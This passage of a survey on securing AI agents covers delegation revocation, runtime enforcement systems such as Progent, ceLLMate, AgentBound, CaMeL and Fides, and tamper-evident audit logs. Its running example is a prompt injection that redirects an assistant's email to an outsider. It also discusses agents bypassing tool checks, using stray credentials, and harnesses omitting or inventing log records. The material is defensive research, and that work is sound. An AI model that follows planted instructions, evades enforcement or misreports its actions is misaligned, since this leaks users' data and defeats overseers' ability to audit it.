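| After delivery | Cannot recall the information | None that undoes the disclosure |

A refund may repair most of the damage from a completed purchase, but there is no comparable remedy once Bob has read the summary. Zhou and Zhang also suggest recording which version of the grant authorized each request, so that the system can identify pending requests that relied on permission the user has since withdrawn.

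Revoking authority is harder in a chain of agents, because after the user revokes the assistant's authority, the reviewing agent, or one further along, may still hold a working token. One solution is to make these tokens expire quickly. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which users register their agents with a central provider and specify which other agents may contact them. An agent with permission gets a one-time key from the provider and exchanges it with the other agent for a token. The token expires after a set time or number of requests, whichever comes first, and the agent then needs a new key.

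A larger number of requests per token means fewer visits to the provider but more opportunity for a compromised agent. For $m$ requests with a limit of $Q$ per token, the added time is

$$(\text{round trip to the provider} + \text{cryptographic work}) \times \lceil m/Q \rceil$$

With $Q = 10$, an agent that makes 100 requests needs ten keys. Syros and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds of cryptographic work per key. When they ran the two agents and the provider on three continents, the system added 0.165 seconds to each task, about 0.6% of the time for an expense report and 0.3% for scheduling a meeting.

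The paper also reports tests of eight kinds of attack. The system stopped seven, including expired tokens, tokens issued to another agent and attempts to register agents without a human user. In the eighth, a malicious agent held a valid token and could act until the token ran out. The paper is inconsistent about whether the victim's owner can stop that agent sooner. One passage implies that removing the agent from the list of permitted contacts ends its token, while another says only that the agent cannot get new keys. The second fits the protocol better, because the receiving agent checks the token's holder, expiry and request count but does not check the list again.

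### Revoking one link in a network

Short-lived tokens do not determine which agents should lose access. Suppose both the assistant and a compliance agent have asked the reviewing agent to check the same records. If the user cancels the report, the assistant's delegation should end, but the compliance work should continue. Cutting off the reviewing agent and every agent below it in the delegation chain would interrupt that work. The reviewing agent may also have passed part of the report to a translation agent at another company, and a revocation that covers only the first company's systems would not remove that agent's access.

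Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the delegations as a graph $G$, with an arrow from each principal to the agents it authorizes. Let $\text{reach}(G)$ be all the agents that some unbroken path connects to a trusted starting point. Withdrawing one delegation $e$ should cut off exactly

$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

which are the agents whose every path ran through $e$. The reviewing agent keeps its access because the path through the compliance agent survives. The translation agent loses access if its only path ran through the assistant's delegation.

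When several delegations are withdrawn, a system needs to calculate their combined effect. Withdrawing only the assistant's delegation or only the compliance agent's leaves the reviewing agent connected, so a system that evaluates the two withdrawals separately cuts off nobody, even though the reviewing agent should lose access when both are withdrawn. In random graphs with shared agents, evaluating withdrawals separately missed at least one agent that should have lost access in about 21% of the sampled cases.

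Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of delegated authority. VERA's answer was correct every time, but its formula defines the correct answer, so the results for the simpler methods are more informative. Cutting off every agent below the withdrawn delegation was right in 35.7% of cases, and it disconnected the shared agent in all 320 cases where that agent should have stayed connected through another path. Revoking only within one organization was right in 49.0% of cases and failed in all 880 where the effects crossed an organizational boundary. These were controlled workflows, so the percentages don't show how often companies would encounter the problem.

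| | SAGA | VERA |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How long and how often one agent can contact another | Which agents keep authority after a withdrawal |
| Security tests | Stopped seven of eight kinds of attack | Rejected all 760 forged or incomplete revocations in the LangGraph replays |
| Added time | 0.165 seconds per task, at ten requests per token | For 2,000 agents, about 2 milliseconds to find who loses access and 464 to verify the proof |
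| Main gap | A valid token can work until it runs out | Delivery of the revocation to every service |

A service runs VERA's verification when it receives a revocation, not at every request. VERA assumes that one surviving path is enough, so an agent that needs approval from two principals at once would require a different formula. If the user withdraws the delegation because an attacker controls the reviewing agent, the company should revoke the reviewing agent itself, because otherwise it would stay connected through the compliance agent.

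*Overlaying Governance* avoids part of the problem of delivering revocations by keeping delegations in a central graph that software checks at each request. VERA lets services check signed evidence on their own, which suits separate organizations, but a service may act on old information. Liu and colleagues estimate how many operations an agent could complete after its authority is revoked by multiplying its rate of operations by the sum of the credential's remaining life and the delay in delivering the revocation. An agent that performs two operations a second, with 60 seconds left on its credential and a 10-second delay, could complete 140. With a SAGA token limited to ten requests, it could make at most ten to the agent that issued the token before it needed another key.

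## Checking actions while the agent runs

A grant that names only Alice as a recipient protects the summary only if software checks each outgoing message against the grant before the message is sent. The assistant must also be unable to bypass this check. If the mail tool refuses Bob's address but the assistant can write a program that contacts the mail server directly, the limit on recipients applies only when the assistant uses the tool.

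*Complete mediation* is the rule that every protected action must pass a check that the agent cannot skip. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among their principles for secure computer systems in 1975. For agents, it means the check has to run outside the model, because text that misleads the model about its task can also mislead it into skipping the check. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) adds that the check should examine the operation that would run, the authenticated caller, the actual resource and the permissions that apply.

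Zhou and Zhang explain why agents make the rule hard to satisfy: one action can have effects in several tools, other agents and outside services. Even the message to Alice passes through several programs. The model requests a call to the mail tool, a tool server carries out the call, and the server opens a network connection through the operating system. If the assistant uses a webmail page instead, a browser sends the request. A company can put an enforcement point at any of these places, but each gives the check different information:

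| Enforcement point | What the check can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient | What the tool does once it runs, and anything the agent does without a checked tool |
| Browser request | The address, type and contents of each web request | Whether the text in a permitted request is harmful, and traffic in other formats |
| Tool-server process | The files, settings and network addresses that the server uses | Misuse of a file or address that the server needs |
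| Operating system | File access, network connections and new programs on the machine | The purpose of an action, and everything that happens on other machines |

### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks every tool call an agent makes. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions.

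In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The list says to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. Once the agent has looked up the account name, "alice", the policy contains a rule that amounts to this:

```
allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"
```

The agent finishes the summary and calls `send_slack_msg` with "alice" as the recipient. Progent collects the rules for that tool, tests any "forbid" rules first, and then checks the call's arguments against the condition of the "allow" rule. The condition is true, so the call goes ahead unchanged.

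Now suppose a planted line in one of the emails leads the agent to address the same message to "bob". The condition is false and no other rule matches, so Progent blocks the call by default. It returns an error message with the reason for the refusal and a suggestion to try other tools or arguments, so the agent can continue with the user's task. Progent checks the condition without using a model, so persuasive wording in the email cannot change the result.

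As with Conseca and DRIFT, a model writes the policy from the user's request. Progent also lets the model propose changes as the agent learns more, which is risky because a proposal may reflect text that an attacker wrote. A conventional solver therefore compares the old and new policies. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

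$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change needs approval. Restricting the Slack recipient to "alice" passes this test, but adding a tool for sending email needs approval. On AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Li and colleagues also used for DRIFT, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on a second benchmark, ASB, using OpenAI's GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies:

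| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | Attacks that succeeded with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agent reportedly maintained its task completion rate on both benchmarks. With other models as the agent, task completion without attacks stayed the same or fell slightly.

The 1.0% comes from a setting in which Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so it measures how good the model's policies were, not what the solver's guarantee adds. When the first policy was frozen for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. In practice the guarantee depends on how carefully a person reviews expansions, and the participants in Yan's experiment often approved unrequested actions.

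Some features of the benchmark also affect the scores. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel over another, because these attacks need no forbidden call. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some of AgentDojo's planted instructions overwrite information the task requires, so the agent fails the task whatever the defence does. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* notes that a live model may never try to follow a planted instruction, in which case the test doesn't show whether the check works. This matters more as models improve. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% with it.

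*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that planted text could cause Progent's update mechanism to loosen the policy. The solver now prevents this from happening silently, but an approver can still accept the looser policy. The paper also objects that Progent does nothing about an attack that changes the agent's written answer, and this is still true because Progent checks only tool calls.

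The two ways to install Progent show how easily a system can fall short of complete mediation. A developer can build Progent into the agent so that it covers all the tools. A user who cannot change the agent's code can route its traffic through a Progent proxy, but the agent's built-in tools may bypass the proxy. For example, an assistant could use a built-in command line to send mail without any check.

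Even a check on every call can fail if a tool does something that its name and arguments don't suggest. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. They propose "effect contracts", which would list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make. A check could compare the contract with the approved policy, but somebody would have to update the contract whenever the tool changes.

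### Requests from a browser

Progent's rules depend on tools whose names describe what they do. A browser agent has tools such as "click" and "type", and a click at the same point on the screen may open an email or delete it, depending on the page. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that blocking a browser agent's tool for visiting a given site did not keep the agent away, because it reached the site through a search engine.

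The system, a Chrome extension, checks the HTTP requests the browser sends to websites. An order on Amazon becomes a request to Amazon's order address, whichever button the agent clicks. The website publishes an "agent sitemap" that translates such requests into named actions, such as "PlaceOrder". Policies then allow each action, deny it, or attach a condition to it.

If the user allows purchases of up to $50, ceLLMate recognizes the agent's order request, compares the total with the limit, and allows or blocks the request. The request does not contain the total, so the extension has to read it from the checkout page beforehand. If the agent changes the quantity and orders before the page updates, the check could use the old total. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk by slowing down the agent's actions. ceLLMate can also count requests, so the agent cannot get around the limit by placing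 two $49 orders.

To test enforcement in the worst case, the researchers replaced the agent with 12 scripts, each of which carried out an attacker's goal on GitLab, a site for managing software code, such as deleting projects or obtaining access for the attacker. The user's task needed only permission to read and write issues, GitLab's discussion threads about problems. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. Every goal required an action outside the policy, so the result confirms that the blocking works, but the test didn't cover attacks that use permitted actions.

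The extension added a modest delay. A test that visited 11 GitLab pages took 13.93 seconds without it and between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds with it, depending on whether the sitemap had 100 or 300 entries. An agent usually spends far longer waiting for its model to respond.

The larger drawback is the work of writing and maintaining sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab operations, and they expect website developers to handle the rest. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, protection falls back to what the browser offers today. The extension also doesn't check WebSocket messages, which many sites use for live updates, because each application encodes them differently.

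### The tool server and the operating system

Many agents reach their tools through Model Context Protocol servers. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), such a server runs as a separate process, holds the credentials for the systems behind it and carries out every request itself. A check on the agent's calls cannot detect what a malicious or faulty server does after receiving them.

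*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each server in a container, which restricts what the server can see of the machine. The server starts with no privileges. A manifest lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and the user approves specific folders and addresses. Servers can run this way without changes.

For example, one malicious server's code in the tests appeared to contact Google Maps but secretly replaced Google's address with another. The container allowed connections only to Google's address, so it blocked the substitute. AgentBound stopped two of four malicious servers from a public dataset, the attacks in six of ten deliberately vulnerable servers, and some of the attacks in a seventh. The attacks it missed stayed within the server's permissions or manipulated only the model. In one, a clock server accessed nothing it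 shouldn't have, but its tool description contained instructions to redirect money transfers that the agent made through a different, legitimate tool.

Containers added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation. Writing the manifests may take more effort. Bühler and colleagues generated them with a model and sent 96 to the servers' developers for review. Most developers did not reply. Those who gave a verdict accepted 17 of 21 manifests.

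AgentBound builds its containers from features of the Linux kernel and from Docker, a widely used container system. A flaw in either could let a server escape its container. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends adding protections that the operating system provides. Seccomp limits which requests a program may make to the Linux kernel, and AppArmor and SELinux enforce an administrator's rules about what each program may access.

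The operating system can also restrict programs that the agent writes for itself, so it can block them from connecting directly to the mail service. It cannot easily check recipients, however, because an encrypted connection to the mail service looks much the same whether the message is for Alice or Bob. The company could therefore use both kinds of control. A tool-call rule would accept only Alice's address, and an operating-system rule would let only the mail tool's server contact the mail service, so that the assistant could not bypass the check on recipients.

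Timing causes problems at this level too. A program may pass a check for one file and then open another if the file name starts referring to a different file in between. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the actual file or other object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms that the operation reaches the same object.

None of these local checks applies once data reaches another company. If the assistant is allowed to upload the records to the hosted analysis service, the company's operating system can control the upload but not what the service does with the records.

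### The confused deputy

The *confused deputy* in Norm Hardy's 1988 article of that name was a compiler. It had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

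The compiler wrote statistics with the company's authority and was supposed to write debugging output with the user's, but it could not tell the operating system which authority it was using. Security researchers call this *ambient authority*, meaning that a program's permissions apply to whatever it does, and it does not have to select the one that justifies a particular action.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference to a resource that also carries permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A user without permission to change the billing file could not pass a capability for it. The compiler would use the user's capability to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics.

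Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy in the same way. The attacker who planted the line asking for a copy to go to Bob may have no access to the records or the user's mail account, but the assistant can use both. If the model follows the line, the mail service accepts the request because the assistant's token is valid. The assistant has then used the user's authority on the attacker's behalf, and the attacker did not have to steal a credential or bypass a check.

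Browser agents have a lot of ambient authority because the browser automatically attaches the user's login to every request to a site where she has an open session. Meng and colleagues analyse an attack on OpenAI's Operator in which text on one website led the agent to collect the user's private email address from another and send it to the attacker. Tool servers can also become confused deputies if they don't identify the caller.

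A capability for the report task would have Alice's address built in. The planted line could supply Bob's name but not a capability for emailing him. Macaroons with a caveat on the recipient or a detailed OAuth authorization request would have a similar effect if the mail service enforced them.

Capabilities solve less of the problem for an agent than they did for the compiler. The compiler's programmers could decide in advance which capability to use for each file, but an agent's model chooses while running, based on text that may include lines written by an attacker. If the assistant also has a capability for writing to Bob for another task, the planted line could lead the model to use it here. The line could also lead the assistant to send Alice the raw records instead of the summary. Preventing both requires controlling which text can influence a call and which data the call can carry.

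### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Information-flow control attaches restrictions to data and keeps them attached as programs copy, combine and summarize it. Two well-known designs for agents, CaMeL and Fides, build on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

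CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent opens any document. In the report task, the planning model would read only the user's instruction, then write a short program to fetch the approved records, have the quarantined model summarize them, look up Alice's address and send her the summary. An interpreter would run the program, track which values each result depends on, and check the policy before each tool call.

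The planted line about Bob would reach only the quarantined model. It could corrupt the summary, for instance by changing a figure, but it could not make the program send a second message, because the program was already complete.

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss in completed tasks. Those defences remove tools the task does not need, mark untrusted text, or repeat the user's instruction. Repeating the instruction is weak protection on its own. In tests for *CapLite* (2026), it let through 969 of 7,432 attacks, or 13%, averaged over eight models. How many tasks CaMeL completes depends on whether they can be planned in advance, which explains how it could do reasonably well on AgentDojo and complete no tasks on the more open-ended AgentDyn.

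Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent can be placed between an existing agent and its tools. Both systems need a model that can write a correct plan or policy. *CapLite* proposes a defence for agents that run on small models, in which no model writes any part of the security controls.

### Labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

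When the agent combines data, Fides combines the labels. The result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. Suppose the set of readers $S_1$ of the sales records is the user, her manager and Alice, while the readers $S_2$ of a staffing note are only the user and her manager. A summary of both can go to a set of recipients $R$ only if

$$R \subseteq S_1 \cap S_2$$

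Alice is not in the intersection, so Fides would block the message. A second rule allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data.

Used alone, these rules would stop too much work. Once a basic agent has read an untrusted document, its whole conversation counts as untrusted, and the system must block even the legitimate message to Alice. Fides avoids this by storing the document in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. For the report task, the steps could be:

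1. The assistant retrieves a document that outsiders can edit. Fides labels it untrusted and stores it in variable A.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarize A. Fides stores the answer in variable B, which is also untrusted.
3. The planning model calls the mail tool with Alice as the recipient and B as the text.
4. Fides checks the labels. The recipient comes from the user's instruction, so it is trusted. The policy permits untrusted text in the message, provided that Alice may read it.

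The request to copy Bob never reaches the planning model. If the model read variable A directly, the conversation would become untrusted and Fides would block later actions that have serious consequences.

Sometimes the planning model needs a fact from a document to choose its next step. Fides can limit the quarantined model to answering "yes" or "no" or choosing from a fixed list, because such a short answer leaves little room for planted instructions. A policy can then accept the answer even though it comes from untrusted text. This is reasonable for checking whether an email contains a meeting request, but it would be dangerous for deciding whether a draft has approval for release, as Zhou and Zhang's yes-or-no example showed.

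### The cost of the labels

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded, after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and the share of tasks that the agent completed without attacks:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
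| Basic agent, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged across the four environments, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks. Adding label checks to it halved this to about 42%. Fides used labels more effectively and completed 50%, but that was still about 40% fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Hiding documents without checking labels let 21 attacks through, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening a variable and continuing.

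The policy should block some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. Fides completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are old, so current ones may well lose fewer tasks to such mistakes, but a better model would not recover the tasks that the policy forbids.

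The zero in the attack column depends partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company labeling its own files does not know in advance which data attackers will use. If it marks a shared folder as trusted and outsiders can write to it, Fides will let instructions planted there influence the agent's plan. The lists of permitted readers can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. This is sensible, but if an email was sent to the wrong person, that person would be listed as a permitted reader.

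People who approve releases may have to relax even a correct label, which security researchers call declassification. The company's records are internal, so a summary of them is internal too, and Fides would block the message to Alice even after the reviewer had approved it. To allow the message, the reviewer's approval could also add Alice to the permitted readers of that exact version of the summary. Careless declassification would undo the protection even if the earlier labels were accurate.

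Fides tracks the data an agent sends, but not what outsiders can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent writes to Alice only when a confidential sales figure falls below a target. Even if the message doesn't mention sales, Alice could learn from receiving it that the figure was low. To prevent this, Fides would have to forbid almost any action visible to outsiders after the agent had read confidential data. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive and accept the leak, as web browsers and earlier data-tracking systems for phones have done.

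Later work extends the approach. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* proposes a design for agents that pass work to each other. It sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so a line planted in the draft would not reach the reviewing agent as an instruction. Zhou and Zhang describe SPIDES, which carries labels from parts of a web page to the agent's clicks and typing, and GAAP, which keeps a record of what an agent has disclosed in earlier tasks. To reduce the number of blocked tasks, Prudentia uses the labels in planning, and APPA lets work continue in isolation after a block.

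Like CaMeL and Fides, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools' own code are trustworthy. The malicious map server violates this assumption. It could receive properly labelled data and send it to an unlisted address despite the labels. AgentBound could block that connection, but it could not detect that the data was confidential. This is a reason to use both labels and AgentBound when an agent has third-party tools.

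### Permitted actions and stray credentials

A check that works perfectly still allows whatever the rules permit. An agent with permission to comment on GitLab issues can post a harmful comment, because ceLLMate does not check the content of comments. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* similarly found, in tests with live models and real tool servers, that permissions for individual calls cannot detect confidential content inside an ordinary argument to an approved destination. In the report task, the assistant could include payroll figures in the message to Alice, and a rule that checks only the recipient would allow the message.

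Labels could catch the payroll figures if the labels were correct. A rule that accepts only the exact version the reviewer approved would be stricter, but it would again depend on the reviewer to notice problems. If a planted line had changed a sales figure before the review and the reviewer missed it, the summary would pass every later check because the assistant would be sending the approved version to the approved recipient.

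Credentials left where an agent can find them can give it authority that nobody meant to grant. Suppose the assistant's request to read a neighbouring folder fails, and it then finds a colleague's API key in a configuration file. The record store would accept the key as genuine. Attenuating the assistant's own token would not help, because the assistant would be using the colleague's key instead.

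In a test of AgentBound that comes close to this case, Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious tool server that tried to steal an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. Without restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. With access to the key file also blocked, it could not read the key. The test shows that isolation can hide a credential, but not how often an agent would look for one, because the server was written to steal the key.

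Hiding every credential is difficult because tools need some of them. Bühler and colleagues examined 296 popular tool servers and found that 79.6% needed to read environment variables. These are settings that a computer passes to a program, and they often include API keys. AgentBound can restrict a server to a list of variables, but it cannot protect a key that someone has pasted into a document the server is allowed to read.

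Limiting the network helps in that case, because an agent cannot use a key if it cannot reach the service that accepts it. But the assistant has to reach the record store to do its work. If it presents the colleague's key there, the store applies her permissions instead of the user's and enters her name in the log.

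## Recording who did what, and on whose authority

The colleague's name in the record store's log would lead an investigator to the wrong person. Even if the log named the assistant, the investigator would not know who had allowed it to open the records. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie each action to a person's authorization.

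### What a record needs to contain

| Field | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| User | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Agent instance | Which running copy of the product acted |
| Model and version | Whether a particular model or update may explain the behaviour |
| Grant and its version | What the agent was allowed to do at that moment, even if the grant has since changed |
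| Approval | Whether a person consented to this action, and to which details |
| Delegation chain | Which agents passed the authority along |
| Action and its arguments | What the agent did, to which recipient and with which file |
| Policy decision | Which rule allowed or blocked the action |
| Outcome | Whether the action took effect |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also proposes logging the user's instruction and the tool outputs that influenced later decisions. The links between each decision and the data behind it take the most resources to record and search. But an investigator can't recover them by rerunning the agent, because the same prompt can produce different actions.

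Logs can easily omit an action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines AIMS, an IETF draft on agent identity that lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. The fields include the requested action but not its arguments, so a log could meet the minimum by recording that an agent sent an email without recording who received it. The EU AI Act's logging rule for high-risk systems also doesn't specify which records would be enough to answer a particular question.

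The outcome also needs its own entry, because it is not yet known when the check allows the action. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker for coding agents that writes one record before an operation and another after it. If the first write fails, the broker does not run the operation. If the second fails, the broker reports the failure but cannot undo the operation.

### The same message under two identities

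Suppose the assistant follows the planted line and sends the summary to Bob. If it has logged in with the user's password, the mail service might record this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:32:08Z",
  "account": "user-4821",
  "action": "send",
  "to": "bob-partner-org",
  "outcome": "delivered"
}
```

With a separate identity for the assistant, a full record of the same event could look like this:

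```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:32:08Z",
  "operation": "op-2207",
  "user": "user-4821",
  "agent": "report-assistant-17",
  "model": "example-model-4.1",
  "grant": "grant-88, version 2",
  "approval": null,
  "delegation": ["user-4821", "report-assistant-17"],
  "action": "send",
  "to": "bob-partner-org",
  "attachment": "hash-of-approved-summary",
  "decision": "allowed under mail.send",
  "outcome": "delivered"
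}
```

From the first entry, an investigator would suspect the user. With the second, the investigator can look up version 2 of the grant, find that it names only Alice, and see that nobody approved Bob. The decision field also shows that the mail service checked only for general permission to send. In its comments to NIST, as summarized by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition asks for this kind of clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did.

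The second entry still does not show why the assistant wrote to Bob. To find out, the investigator needs to know which documents the assistant had read.

No single system is likely to hold all these fields. The mail service records the recipient and the outcome, the login service records the grant and any approval, and the assistant's software records the model. The operation number lets an investigator match their entries. Without it, they have to match entries by time and content, which gets harder when several agents work on the same task.

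### What a hash chain can detect

Someone who wants to hide the leak could change "Bob" to "Alice" in the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Let $e_i$ be the $i$-th log entry and $H$ a hash function. Each hash, or fingerprint, covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

The chain begins with a fixed value, $h_0$. Here is a three-entry chain with made-up, shortened fingerprints:

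| Entry | Event | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 names Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads the records | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | The assistant sends the summary to Bob | 7c09 | e2b5 |
| 3 | The assistant closes the task | 58d3 | 91fa |

If the forger changes only the name, an auditor who recomputes the second fingerprint gets e2b5, but the log contains 7c09. If the forger also replaces 7c09 with e2b5, the mismatch moves to the third entry. A forger who can rewrite every later fingerprint produces a consistent chain, but it ends in 91fa instead of 58d3, so anyone who kept a copy of 58d3 can tell that something changed.

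That copy has to be somewhere the forger cannot reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026) lets operators store the latest fingerprint in external storage that permits additions but no changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) and several other systems put fingerprints on a blockchain. An outside copy also reveals whether somebody has removed the last few entries, because without it the shortened chain would pass every check. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* serves the same purpose by returning each record's fingerprint and signature to the agent's environment as a receipt.

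These methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey later showed how to protect log entries written before an attacker took over the computer. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach arranged fingerprints in a tree, so that the number of steps needed to check one entry grows only with the logarithm of the log's length and is about 20 for a million entries.

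Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging website certificates, uses such a tree across the internet. Its designers recognized that a dishonest operator could show different people different versions of the log. *NovaFabric* guards against this by having independent witnesses sign each new state of the log before anyone accepts it.

However, a chain protects only what is written to it. If the assistant's software never logs the message to Bob, entry 3 directly follows entry 1 and every fingerprint is still correct. If the software wrongly records "Alice" from the start, the chain preserves the false entry.

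In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider, then made aider's harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, write false records. In 14 runs the harness omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without tampering. When the model behind SWE-agent, another coding agent, requests several tool calls at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

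Zhao gives a general argument for why better seals cannot solve this. Let $R(w)$ be the records that a history of events $w$ leaves behind. Suppose the company claims that every message had a valid grant, and that this is true in history $w_1$ but false in $w_2$. If

$$R(w_1) = R(w_2)$$

then nobody can tell from those records alone whether the claim is true. When the agent's software writes all the records, an unauthorized message that it leaves out produces exactly this situation.

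### Three sources of evidence

An investigator can get around the problem by comparing records from different writers:

| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account, including its harness's log | The documents it read, the tools it called and the reasons it gave | The harness can omit or invent events, and the model's reasons may be wrong |
| The operator's log, from its login service and gateways | Grants, approvals, policy decisions and requests that passed through a gateway | It misses actions that bypass the gateway, and the operator can alter it |
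| The receiving service's log | The request that arrived, the credential and the result | It usually lacks the user's instruction and the reason for the action |

In a constructed example, Zhao uses three separate logs to check a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email". He first makes the claim precise: every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March had a grant, approved beforehand by a signed-in person, that named the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log. The first two emails come out as follows:

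- For one email, the server logged the user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the sending three seconds later, and the gateway logged delivery one second after that. The recipient and attachment match in all three logs, so this email complied.
- For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation that someone clicked in its chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log contains no grant for it. This one email proves the firm's claim false.

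A third email has no grant in any surviving log, but the server's log for that hour is missing. Zhao calls this case undecidable because the grant may have existed. The gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the unlogged email, or a person may have used the same account.

As the example shows, a company needs only one email without a grant to disprove such a claim, but to support it, the company needs evidence that no email is missing from the logs. Zhao's proofs assume that the independent logs are accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent, so they do not apply if that team also administers the gateway. Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

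### Careful readers and a second log

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could do without a second log. They took 115 records of coding tasks and made one change to a copy of each, removing, rewriting or adding a single item. Three models and a panel of 20 people then judged whether individual records had been altered. The last row of the table gives the result of comparing records with a second log, using a different set of runs:

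| Method | Altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with a second log | 64 of 66 (97%) | 0 of 84 |

The researchers had refined their changes until a strong model could not pick them out even with both versions side by side, so cruder forgeries might be easier to detect. The models still worked out what the agent had been trying to fix in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

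The second log came from the agents' sandbox and recorded what passed between the harness and the model, and which programs ran. Comparing the two logs revealed omissions, which were items missing from the harness's record, and fabrications, which were items found only in the harness's record. The comparison detected 109 of another 115 altered records, which spanned five formats.

This is the strongest experimental result on agent records discussed here, but it covers only what happened in a run, not who authorized it. The sandbox's log would record that the assistant called the mail tool with Bob's address, but not whether the user had approved him. An outsider would also have to trust whoever runs the sandbox. The model's provider could offer a further check, since its stored copies of the calls matched the sandbox's log exactly.

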